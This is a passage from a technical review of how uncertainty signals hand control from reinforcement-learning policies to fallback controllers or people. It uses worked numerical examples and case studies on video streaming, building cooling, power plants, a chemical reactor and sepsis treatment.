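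The usual remedy for rapid switching is to leave a gap between the thresholds, for example by handing over when the signal is above 0.4 and handing back only when it is below 0.25 and the fallback has been in control for a minimum time. A slower cycle can remain, in which the policy steers a warehouse robot into an unfamiliar aisle, the fallback brings it back, the signal drops, and the policy sets off for the same aisle again. Limiting how many times per hour control can return to the policy would end this cycle and bring in a person.

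The cause of the alarm also determines when the fallback should hand back control. It can do so after an oddly shaped crate as soon as the robot has put the crate down. But if the gripper is worn, the fallback should keep control until someone has repaired it, even if the next crate looks familiar and the signal falls.

### How many harms a handover prevents

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions, 100 in critical cases and 9,900 in ordinary ones. It causes harm in half of the critical cases and none of the ordinary ones, so without a handover there are 50 harms. The signal flags 95 of the critical cases and 396 of the ordinary ones. The table compares two fallbacks, both of which cause harm in 0.5 percent of ordinary cases, for example because the robot brakes abruptly without needing to.

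| Source of harm | Fallback harms in 10% of critical cases | Fallback harms in 50% of critical cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 missed critical cases, left to the policy | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95 critical cases handed over | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| 396 ordinary cases handed over | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 14.0 | 52.0 |

The better fallback prevents 36 of the 50 harms. The other makes the system slightly worse than having no handover, even though the signal detects 95 percent of the critical cases. With this signal, a fallback reduces the total number of harms only if it causes harm in fewer than about 48 percent of the critical cases it receives.

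Catching more critical cases can also increase harm. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99 of them but flags 2,970 ordinary cases. With the better fallback, the total rises from 14 to about 25, because unnecessary handovers now cause about 15 harms. A higher threshold that catches 80 critical cases and flags 99 ordinary ones gives 18.5. If p is the probability that a case is critical, handing it over reduces the expected harm when

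0.5p > 0.1p + 0.005(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 1.2 percent. The operator should lower the threshold only as long as the additional cases it flags meet this condition.

Even at the middle threshold, about four in five alarms are false. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can lead operators to ignore alerts. If the fallback is a person who ignores half the alarms at random, the total rises from 14 to about 32.

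The calculation treats the cases as separate, but in operation the policy's earlier actions determine the state in which the fallback takes over. The fallback's harm rate may therefore be higher after a late handover than in tests where it was in control from the start.

### Three signals on video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of signals for this purpose. Their policy was Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the bitrate for each four-second piece of a streamed video. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple and widely tested rule. The score added up the bitrates and subtracted penalties for pauses and for changes in bitrate. They compared three signals:

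- Novelty detection summarises recent network speeds and checks whether they fall inside a boundary drawn around most of the training data.
- Policy disagreement compares the action probabilities of five policies that differ only in their starting weights.
- Value disagreement compares five networks' estimates of the value of the current state under a single policy.

With novelty detection, the system switched to the fallback after three unfamiliar readings in a row. For each of the two ensembles, it dropped the two outputs furthest from the average and measured the disagreement among the other three. It switched when the variance of that disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for long enough. Rotman and colleagues set the ensemble thresholds so that all three signals gave the same score under training conditions, which makes the comparison under other conditions fair.

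They used two sets of recorded mobile-network speeds, from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial ones. Training on each set and testing on the other five gave 30 mismatched pairs. They rescaled the results so that choosing bitrates at random scores 0 and Buffer-Based scores 1.

When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve alone did best, Buffer-Based did worst, and the systems with a handover were in between, losing some performance to unnecessary handovers. In the mismatched pairs, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than random choice. All three signals improved Pensieve's minimum, mean and median scores, but by different amounts.

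Policy disagreement still did worse on average than random choice. Its median was slightly higher than those of the other two signals, so a few very bad results pulled its average down. Novelty detection had the best minimum and mean, and value disagreement had the best maximum. Rotman and colleagues suggest that policies trained in the same conditions can learn different but equally good behaviour. These policies then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be high to avoid constant handovers, and a high threshold fails to detect unfamiliar conditions. The value networks don't have this problem because they all evaluate the same policy.

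How well novelty detection works depends partly on the fallback. Buffer-Based scores 1 in every mismatched pair by definition, and Pensieve usually scores less, so switching whenever conditions look unfamiliar rarely lowers the score much. Value disagreement can leave Pensieve in control in unfamiliar conditions where Pensieve still does well, which probably explains why value disagreement has the higher maximum score. With a worse fallback, unnecessary handovers would lower the score more, and the ranking might change.

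The way of combining readings may also have affected the results. When disagreement stays high but constant, its variance is zero, so the rule can miss it. Dropping two of the five outputs can also hide a warning. If the value networks predict 2, 10, 10, 10 and 20, dropping the 2 and the 20 leaves three identical predictions.

The signals were fast enough to use during operation, taking between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds per decision. Training times differed much more, from less than eight seconds for the novelty detector to about four hours for each value network and about eight hours for each policy.

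These results provide little evidence about actions missing from a log. Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve by interaction in an emulated network, where it could try every bitrate, and then froze it. The mismatched tests changed the network speeds, a part of the state that the novelty detector monitors directly. A policy trained on logs might choose an unrecorded bitrate at a familiar network speed. The detector would not flag this because it doesn't use the action.

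### Setting the threshold from known failures

Rotman and colleagues matched the thresholds to performance in normal conditions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) instead bases thresholds on states where the policy is known to do badly. The policy controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated electricity distribution network. It was trained by interaction, like Pensieve, with a bonus for trying uncertain actions.

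To set the threshold, Zhang runs the policy in held-out scenarios, such as surges in demand or a loss of solar power, and compares it with a reference policy treated as optimal. A state is critical if the deployed policy's later costs or violations of network limits exceed the reference policy's by more than a set margin. The threshold is a low quantile of the epistemic signal in these critical states. With 200 critical states and a miss tolerance of 10 percent, the threshold would be about the 20th lowest value, so about 180 of the states would trigger a handover.

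The fallback solves an optimisation problem for the current hour, using a model of the network and its limits. Zhang reports how often it took over in new episodes, and how much of the policy's shortfall in critical states it removed:

| Miss tolerance | Episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Much of the benefit comes from using the fallback so often. If an operator handed over 75.8 percent of episodes at random, and the fallback removed the whole excess in each, the expected reduction would be about 75.8 percent. Choosing the episodes with the signal raises the reduction to 94.0 percent. At the higher tolerance, the reduction is 61.5 percent with random handover and 88.0 percent with the signal. The signal therefore does identify the worse cases, but the policy hands over in most of the test episodes.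 Whether running two controllers is justified depends on how much the policy saves in the remaining episodes.

The rule limits the number of missed critical states only if future critical states resemble those used for calibration. It sets no limit on false alarms, because ordinary states don't influence the threshold. It also needs the reference policy's results in the same states. A simulator can provide these, but a hospital's log contains only what happened under the recorded treatment. Zhang recalibrated the threshold for every trained ensemble because the signal's scale differed between ensembles. An operator who retrains a policy has to do the same.

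Zhang's results are a reason to prefer value disagreement to novelty detection. Both separated unfamiliar episodes from normal ones well. Value disagreement was higher for a randomly chosen unfamiliar episode than for a randomly chosen normal one 97 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the number of critics in the ensemble. Four detectors based on distance or density achieved about 97 to 98 percent. But value disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the four detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22. An unfamiliar pattern of demand may be easy to handle, and distance from the data doesn't show whether it is.

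The fallback minimises the cost of the current hour, so it may drain a battery that the network needs in the evening. Zhang also simulates attackers who falsify sensor readings, and the epistemic signal generally rises as the attack gets stronger. But a fallback that uses the same false readings would optimise for the wrong network state.

### Handover for policies trained on logs

RBWE, the video-call system of Kai and colleagues, uses a policy trained offline on records of Microsoft Teams calls. Every 60 milliseconds, the policy proposes a bitrate and ten critics estimate its value. If the critics' relative disagreement is at most 0.4, the system uses the proposed bitrate. Otherwise it uses the bitrate from Google Congestion Control, the standard controller, which keeps running so that the fallback is ready at every step.

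Kai and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 for relative disagreement empirically, to balance sensitivity against stable performance. The rule they describe treats each decision separately, without smoothing or a minimum time in fallback, so it could switch in and out of fallback repeatedly when the disagreement is close to 0.4.

A test on about 400 emulated calls compared RBWE with the standard controller, using a quality score that combines video quality with network performance. At the 10th percentile, which one call in ten falls below, RBWE scored 60.0, the standard controller 50.6, and an earlier offline-trained controller 56.1. The average scores were closer, at 67.6 for RBWE and 65.9 for the standard controller. RBWE scored worse on delay, at 43.8 against 61.2.

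A handover should improve the worst calls, and they did improve, but the experiment can't show that the handover was the cause. Kai and colleagues report no test with the fallback switched off and no count of how often it took over. RBWE also has a different policy, which lowers its own bitrate when the range of plausible bitrates is wide. When this policy was tested separately on recorded states, without controlling the calls, its rate of overestimating the available bandwidth was 0.31, compared with 0.49 for the controllers in the dataset. The policy alone could therefore account for much of the gain.

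RBWE falls back on the standard controller, the system it is meant to improve on. When the signal triggers, the handover protects the call from the new policy's mistakes, but the standard controller's bitrate may also be poor under the same difficult conditions.

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of switching more directly. They trained an offline policy with ten critics and a separate policy that imitates the recorded actions. At each step, both propose an action. The system uses the offline policy's action if

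median value − fσ ≥ median value of the imitated action

where the left side refers to the offline policy's action, σ is the critics' disagreement about it and f sets the strength of the penalty. There is no fixed threshold on uncertainty, since a higher estimated value can compensate for more disagreement.

In the earlier four-model example, setting f = 1 gives the untried action its pessimistic score of 4.3. This is below the familiar action's median of 10, so the system imitates the data. With f = 0.1, the untried action scores 10.3, so the system tries it.

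Neggatu and colleagues set f higher when the returns in the dataset vary less. This variation mostly measures how diverse the recorded behaviour is, although they describe it as aleatoric uncertainty. A dataset that mixes an expert with a beginner would have widely varying returns even if nothing were random.

The table shows some of their D4RL results. In the maze, reaching the goal every time scores 100.

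| Dataset | Offline policy alone | Imitation alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, expert data | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre data | 100.7 | 51.5 | 101.8 |
| Hopper, expert data | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 |
| Medium-sized maze, diverse data | 2.7 | 0 | 71.0 |

In the first two rows, the system nearly matches or slightly exceeds the better policy, with no advance information about which one is better. In the maze, each policy almost always fails alone, but switching between them reaches the goal in most attempts, probably because each policy handles parts of the route that the other can't. Requiring the system to stay in fallback for a long minimum time might remove this benefit.

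On Hopper with expert data, the fallback imitation policy scored 110.6 on its own, but the switching system scored only 37.8. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the narrow data made the critics overconfident, so their disagreement was an unreliable signal outside the data. The system kept using an offline policy that almost always failed. Narrow expert data is common where offline learning is most attractive, such as in records of skilled physicians following a protocol.

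In real deployments, an imitating policy is also a weaker fallback than these scores suggest. It learned from the same records as the offline policy, so it is unreliable in states that the records don't contain. If the offline policy has already led a patient or a robot into such a state, both policies are extrapolating.

### Hazards that arrive before the signal

A changed environment may cause harm while the uncertainty signal stays low, as in the earlier example of the worn wheel. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* tested this on four simulated tasks. Its detector uses five networks trained to reconstruct each state from the previous one, and raises an alarm when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. The comparison included a detector that estimates uncertainty with dropout.

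The table shows results for two of the tasks. Each number is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to an abnormal case than to a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Type of change | Dropout uncertainty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Unfamiliar states | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Lunar lander | Changed physics | 0.583 | 0.714 |
| Four-legged robot | Unfamiliar states | 0.877 | 0.936 |
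| Four-legged robot | Changed physics | 0.376 | 0.860 |

The two detectors were about equally good at recognising unfamiliar states in the lunar lander. When the physics changed, uncertainty was much less useful, and for the four-legged robot it was more often lower than higher. A system that relies only on uncertainty could therefore leave the policy in control after a motor has weakened.

The paper's conformal threshold is calculated only from normal transitions, so it can control the rate of false alarms. It can't guarantee a detection rate, although the paper describes it as doing so, because how often a weakened motor triggers an alarm depends on how much the weakness changes the next state.

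When the networks compared a state with the one two steps earlier instead of one step earlier, detection became more accurate but took more steps. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* also found that the prediction horizon affects both the delay and the kinds of change a detector can find. It therefore reports the delay and the false alarm rate as well as overall accuracy. An operator needs all three, since a detector can find every fault but still be too slow to prevent a fall.

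Simple detectors can work as well as complex ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data, and matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports no measurable advantage from comparing how likely a transition is forwards and backwards, and a simpler version that used only the forward direction raised the alarm sooner. But averaging over an episode can delay detection. If a fault begins in the last tenth of an episode, at least nine tenths of the averaged data still come from normal operation.

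Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and takes a reading every tenth of a second. If the alarm needs three readings to detect a fault, it goes off after 0.3 seconds, and the fallback needs another 0.2 seconds to take over. By then the robot has moved 1 metre, which is too far if a person stands 80 centimetres away. If the fallback is a remote operator who needs five seconds to understand the situation, the robot moves more than 10 metres, so it has to stop or slow down by itself while it waits.

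An alternative is to hand over control when the system could soon cause harm, whether or not the policy is uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes a controller that computes which states the system could reach within a short time. If any of them is unsafe, a safety controller takes over. This can also prevent harm from actions that the dataset covers well and whose estimated values have low uncertainty, such as driving close to people when the reward doesn't penalise it. The method requires a definition of the unsafe states and a reliable model of how the system moves. For example, if a robot's brakes have worn since the model was built, the robot may need more distance to stop than the model predicts.

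The fallback also has to be safe in the state where it takes over. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone that lands when its vision system becomes unreliable, which could be dangerous if the drone is above trees or a road. The method therefore plans the drone's normal flight so that a safe fallback remains available, which may mean avoiding a shorter route over a road. For a patient, the equivalent is to avoid a treatment that leaves the physician no acceptable alternative if the signal rises later.

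A stronger guarantee is possible when engineers already have a controller that provably reaches the goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses such a controller as a fallback for a trained policy, and the policy's critic determines which one acts. Under stated assumptions, the combined system is also guaranteed to reach the goal, and the paper bounds how far it may move from the goal on the way. Many applications of offline learning lack such a controller. In sepsis treatment, for example, the fallback is a physician.

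Each handover takes up some of a physician's limited time, even when it does no harm. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent can learn when to ask for help if requests are penalized and it never met the expert during training. Its benchmark uses simulated experts. A real physician who takes over an unfamiliar case needs time to read the chart, so the system should ask early enough to wait for the answer.

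## Judging whether uncertainty made a real system safer

Measuring how much an uncertainty signal contributes to safety requires comparing systems that differ only in that signal. A system that hands over control when it is uncertain may run for months without harming anyone, even if the signal prevents no harm. The policy may be safe anyway, or a hard limit, an older controller or a person may catch its mistakes.

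### What a convincing test compares

A convincing test meets four conditions:

- It counts the hazard directly, for example frozen video or overheated reactors, instead of inferring it from the return.
- It runs the same policy with and without the signal. If the signal acts only during training, this means training a second policy without it.
- It runs the fallback controller alone.
- It includes conditions unlike the training data, since an epistemic signal should rarely change anything in familiar conditions.

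The table shows invented results for a warehouse robot whose signal hands over half of all decisions.

| System | Dropped crates per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| New policy alone | 50 |
| New policy, handing over half of its decisions at random | 40 |
| Old controller alone | 30 |
| New policy, handing over when the signal is high | 25 |

Dropped crates fell from 50 in the first row to 25 in the last, but only part of that reduction can be credited to the signal. Going back to the old controller would have prevented 20 drops, and handing over at random would have prevented 10. If the last row were 35 instead of 25, the signal would still be picking out the riskier decisions, but the warehouse would be safer without the new policy.

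Measuring a change in the rate of a rare harm also requires a very large test. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases and the signal halves that rate, a test needs about 47,000 cases with the signal and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Most deployments of offline-trained policies have produced far less data than that.

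### Video calls: caution learned from logs

*Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Its system, also called Mowgli, sets the bitrate of video calls every 50 milliseconds, like RBWE. Agarwal and colleagues had no access to a company's service, so they ran Google Congestion Control, the standard controller, on emulated networks and trained Mowgli on the logs.

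The logs suit offline learning because the standard controller usually makes the right change too late. After one sudden drop in bandwidth, it took 3 seconds to lower its bitrate far enough, and after one increase it took 40 seconds to catch up. Agarwal and colleagues tested an idealised controller that knew the true bandwidth but could use only bitrates found in the same log. It raised the average bitrate by 19 percent and cut freezes by 80 percent. A better policy therefore mostly needs to take recorded actions at different times, which departs less from the data than giving a dose that no patient has received.

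Mowgli deals with missing data through conservative Q-learning, which adds a term to the critic's training loss:

α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions)

Mowgli trains its critic with a term that penalises departures from the log without estimating how uncertain each value is. If the critic values the policy's choice at 14 and the recorded one at 10, reducing this term lowers the 14 and raises the 10. The term has no effect when the policy chooses the recorded actions. To account for randomness in the network, the critic also learns 128 quantiles of the return. Agarwal and colleagues describe no penalty on the spread of these quantiles, so the distribution affects how the critic learns but does not make the policy avoid risk.

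Across several percentiles of the emulated calls, Mowgli raised the bitrate by 15 to 39 percent and cut freezes by 60 to 100 percent compared with the standard controller. The 100 percent probably comes from a percentile such as the median, where Mowgli's calls had no freezes. Freezes directly measure a hazard, because the reward contains only throughput, delay and packet loss.

The table compares the 90th percentile of the share of each call that was frozen, a value that one call in ten exceeds. The figures for the two reduced versions are calculated from the multiples that Agarwal and colleagues report.

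| Controller | Frozen share of the call |
|---|---|
| Idealised controller | 0.7% |
| Policy trained by interaction | 2.4% |
| Mowgli | 2.9% |
| Standard controller | 7.1% |
| Mowgli without the return distribution | about 30% |
| Mowgli without the conservative term | about 33% |

Removing either component made the policy freeze calls several times as much as the standard controller it was meant to replace. Removing the return distribution also lowered the bitrate by 5.6 percent. The two components' contributions can't be added up, because each reduced version still contained the other component. The comparison also doesn't show that the distribution helped by representing chance correctly, since learning a whole distribution may also make the critic's training more stable.

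A video system can reduce freezes by sending a poorer picture, so a test has to report picture quality as well as freezes. Mowgli's setting of α improved both freezes and bitrate compared with the standard controller. Increasing α from that setting cut freezes by roughly another 57 percent but lowered the bitrate by between 35 and 72 percent. Reducing it raised the bitrate by 6.6 percent but made freezes 1.8 times as common.

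The results were much worse on unfamiliar networks. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on logs from LTE and 5G networks and tested it on slower wired and 3G networks, the median bitrate was 45.8 percent lower than with a policy trained on the right logs. The 75th-percentile freeze rate rose from 0.77 percent to roughly 31 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for the standard controller. Agarwal and colleagues write that Mowgli learns to imitate the standard controller where the logs are too sparse, but a good imitation would have frozen about as rarely as the controller did. The conservative term can keep the policy close to the recorded actions only in states that the logs contain.

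Mowgli also has no way to hand over control during a call. It keeps only the policy after training, so the critic and the conservative term are not used during calls. The design includes monitoring the logs for changes in the network and retraining after detecting one, but by then some calls have already gone badly.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried Mowgli on real 4G networks. They trained it on more than eight hours of calls from Princeton and San Jose, then alternated it with the standard controller in tests in those cities and in New York and Nashville. Mowgli's bitrate was higher at every reported percentile, by 2 to 21 percent in the new cities. Freezes did not differ detectably between the two.

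The real trial, with 120 runs per controller in each pair of cities, was too small to settle whether Mowgli reduces freezes. If one run in ten freezes under the standard controller and Mowgli reduces this by 60 percent, to one in 25, a comparison of that size has a less than 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising the chance to 80 percent would take about 280 runs per controller. The large reduction in freezes is therefore a result about emulated networks, and the real trial neither confirms nor refutes it.

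### Cooling two buildings

Trials on physical equipment are rarer still. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that real-world use occurs mainly where the risk is low, as in managing a building's energy. The best-documented example is BCOOLER, described by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind and Google used it to control the machines that chill water for air conditioning at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

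BCOOLER attaches uncertainty to the safety limits themselves. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures and flows, over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, the system generates up to 100,000 possible actions and discards those for which

average prediction + ensemble disagreement > limit

If the water must not exceed 45 °F, BCOOLER accepts an action with a predicted peak of 44.5 °F and a disagreement of 0.3 °F, but rejects one with the same prediction and a disagreement of 0.8 °F. Uncertainty about the temperature matches the hazard better than uncertainty about the return would. From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding the disagreement. In 5 percent of decisions, it favours uncertain actions instead, to gather informative data.

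In each building, BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each switch. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It stayed within the limits about as often as the existing controller.

This is a good comparison with the fallback alone, and it counts violations directly. But Luo and colleagues did not run BCOOLER without the disagreement term. They explain that changing weather and equipment would have made such a comparison take longer than the trial allowed. So nobody knows how many violations the term prevented.

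Several other safeguards could have produced the same record:

- The system could choose only actions that met 59 fixed limits on the controls.
- The building's management software checked every action and could change it.
- A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run.
- Control returned to the existing controller if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no acceptable action.
- Staff could switch BCOOLER off at any time, and after a shutdown someone had to switch it on again by hand.

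An early fault shows why these safeguards mattered. The existing controller rarely varied its settings, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand alone, and changing the action barely changed the prediction. Since all ten networks had this fault, their predictions of an action's effect would have been similar, and the ensemble would have given little warning. The ordinary prediction error was also low.

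Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the model against facts engineers already knew, such as that running two chillers uses more energy than one when demand is low, and less when demand is high. They corrected the fault by selecting the inputs for each prediction and by training only on data BCOOLER had collected itself, although the old controller had left about ten times as much data. BCOOLER also retrained every day, so its success is only partly evidence about learning from a fixed record.

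BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F too high relative to the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47 °F and still deliver water at the 45 °F limit. If a technician corrected the thermometer, the same setting would deliver water at 47 °F. Networks trained on the earlier data would all still predict 45 °F, so a measured violation, not the uncertainty estimate, would return control to the old controller.

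A later trial could isolate the effect of the disagreement term by using the same daily rotation, running BCOOLER with the term on some days and without it on others while keeping all the other safeguards in place. Small violations of the limits are tolerable in a cooling system and happen fairly often, so the trial could measure a difference without endangering anyone.

### Coal plants and operators

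*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied offline learning to coal-fired power plants, where mistakes are more serious. It recommends settings for a plant, and four plants in China have used it. It trains on one to two years of a plant's records, which cover more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls.

DeepThermal uses uncertainty only in training. It learns a simulator from the records, then checks the simulated experience before using it. First, it adds small random changes to a simulated state and action, and discards the case if the simulator's prediction varies too much. Then it estimates how common similar cases are in the records and reduces the reward of the rare ones. A separate critic predicts violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature. For the reward, DeepThermal takes the lower of two critics' estimates, as many pessimistic algorithms do. Zhan and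 colleagues point out that doing the same for violations would be dangerous, because it would underestimate them.

The cost limit applies to a weighted, discounted sum over time, so a policy can meet it and still briefly exceed a pressure limit. Su and colleagues note that most limits in power systems must hold at every moment.

In the plants, DeepThermal displays recommended settings and an operator decides whether to follow them. Settings that differ from the recommendation by a large amount appear in red, and those that differ by a medium amount appear in yellow. The colors do not show how well the data support the recommendation. The operator therefore sees the strongest prompt to act where current practice and the policy differ most, which is also where the policy may be furthest from the records.

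The published plant tests lasted about one to two hours. Zhan and colleagues compared combustion efficiency before and after operators began following the recommendations, and reported maximum increases of 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Reporting the maximum exaggerates the effect. If efficiency fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 20 independent readings will be about 0.37 points above the average even if nothing has changed. Other measurements do suggest a real improvement. Unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 percent in one test, and the exhaust gas cooled by more than 8 °C in another. But no similar unit was running under ordinary control at the same time, so changes in the coal or the load could account for part of the improvement.

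The tests are weaker evidence about safety. Zhan and colleagues state that the plants operated safely, but their plant results cover efficiency and emissions and do not compare the number of violations with and without DeepThermal. They varied the filters' thresholds only on a simulated running robot, where a stricter filter helped when the learned simulator was poor and hurt when it was good. In the plants, trained operators could reject the policy's recommendations, which is the most likely reason that a bad one would have done no damage. It would be useful to know how often they did so, because the uncertainty filters may have failed each time.

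### Safety without an uncertainty estimate

A recent trial shows that a learned policy can control a real heating network with ordinary safeguards and no uncertainty signal. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses the policy, which learned in a simulator rather than from logs and controlled the network of a research factory in Darmstadt. A rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in a storage tank left a fixed range, 45 to 85 °C during production. Local controllers continued to run the pumps and valves, and another rule kept each generator running for at least three hours after it started.

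The network ran stably, although the policy performed much worse than in simulation. Stable operation under similar safeguards is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate has any effect. BCOOLER's record of staying within its limits is weak evidence for the same reason.

A fallback triggered by a measured limit works here because a large tank of water heats and cools slowly, but it works less well on a fast system. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error on video calls, with a fallback that took over once the policy had overloaded the network. Even so, 43 percent of the calls during training froze more than under the standard controller, in the worst case by 79 percentage points. An uncertainty signal that rises before the action can help most in systems like this, where a fallback triggered by a measured limit acts too late.

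Another approach is to correct the policy's actions instead of replacing them. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested this on a simulated chemical reactor that can overheat uncontrollably. A neural network trained on the records predicts the total deviation, which is the polymer concentration's distance from its target plus the temperature's distance from its target. At every step, the system shifts the policy's action slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted deviation. The network is designed so that its prediction is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the action, which means these shifts can't get stuck in a false minimum.

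The table gives average scores for starting the reactor and for switching to a product with a lower or higher polymer concentration. In each column, 0 is the worst run in the training data and 100 is the best. IQL is the offline algorithm that UNIQ extends.

| Policy | Start-up | Lower concentration | Higher concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controllers in the data | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
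| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Durkin and colleagues ran the same policies with and without the correction. The correction greatly improved the weak imitation policy. It slightly lowered IQL's average score but raised IQL's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1, which matters more for safety.

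These scores are rewards, however, and a runaway reaction affects them only through a large penalty. The predicted cost is also a poor measure of that danger. Being 3 degrees too cold raises it as much as being 3 degrees too hot, although only the hot reactor is closer to a runaway. If an action brings the concentration 5 units closer to its target and makes the reactor 3 degrees too hot, the cost falls by 2 and the correction favours the action. The comparison with conventional control is also generous to the corrected policy. The controllers in the data had randomly chosen settings, many of them poor, and their best runs scored 100 by definition, above the corrected policy's average in every column.

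The correction contains no uncertainty estimate, although the experiments produced a clear sign of uncertainty. Durkin and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same cost data. It predicted cost more accurately than the convex network, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but its corrections were less reliable. During the runs, the convex network's slope consistently pointed towards cooler coolant, while the ordinary network's often pointed towards warmer coolant. Each network controlled its own runs, so the states were not identical. Still, when two models trained on the same records give opposite corrections, an operator has good reason to let a conventional controller act until someone finds out which is right.

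### Sepsis and the missing outcome

Sepsis treatment would be the hardest test for a deployed policy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision-support system trained on intensive care records. The earlier AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of treatments, but this system used only nine so that the records would contain enough examples of each.

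For each hour and treatment, the system estimates a distribution of returns, where survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. An ensemble trained on resampled groups of patients estimates how uncertain those estimates are, and a third model estimates what physicians would usually do. The system combines all three into a recommendation, using weights the clinician can set. It separates the spread of outcomes from uncertainty due to limited data, and shows both to the person who makes the final decision.

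The estimates were plausible for patients held out of training. For patients who later died, the average distribution had two peaks 48 hours before death, and probability shifted towards the lower peak as death approached. The ensemble's uncertainty rose when a patient deteriorated. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute this to such states being rare in the records and to decline having many possible causes.

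This shows that the system can identify patients in danger, but not that it can determine which treatment would save them. If a patient died without vasopressors that the system would have recommended, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have survived with them.

Comparing patients whose physicians happened to agree with the system to those whose physicians did not can mislead. Suppose 40 percent of severely ill patients and 5 percent of mildly ill patients die, whatever the treatment.

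| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and system agreed | 100 | 900 | 85 |
| Physician and system disagreed | 700 | 300 | 295 |

Patients died more than three times as often when the physician departed from the recommendation, but following it would not have saved anyone. An analyst can correct for this if the chart records how severe each case was, but not if physicians acted on information missing from the chart.

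The study's data omitted, for example, families' decisions to stop intensive treatment, which they often make after talking to the physician. The system recommended vasopressors for patients close to death far more often than physicians gave them. Physicians used them about 40 percent of the time on average, and much less in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues caution that this difference does not mean the physicians were wrong. A critic trained on records without those family decisions may link a lack of vasopressors with death partly because both can follow from the same decision to stop treatment.

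Uncertainty estimates did not expose the problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues tried another distributional algorithm, a different way of sampling the records, and a rule that gave vasopressors only if enough ensemble members agreed. All three versions led to similar recommendations, but they were all trained on the same incomplete charts.

The pattern of uncertainty also limits how much a handover could achieve. In stable patients, the estimated values of different treatments are almost equal, because they are calculated as if the system could correct a poor choice an hour later. In deteriorating patients, the choice matters much more, but the ensemble's estimates are less certain. Returning uncertain cases to the physician would therefore hand back many of the decisions that affect survival most, and leave the system advising mainly where its advice makes little difference. That may be the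 right division of labour, but a low rate of harm among the remaining cases would be weak evidence that the advice was good.

Off-policy evaluation relies on the same charts and cannot show whether a warning would have changed what a particular physician did. Physicians may ignore a warning, or trust a recommendation too much when no warning appears.

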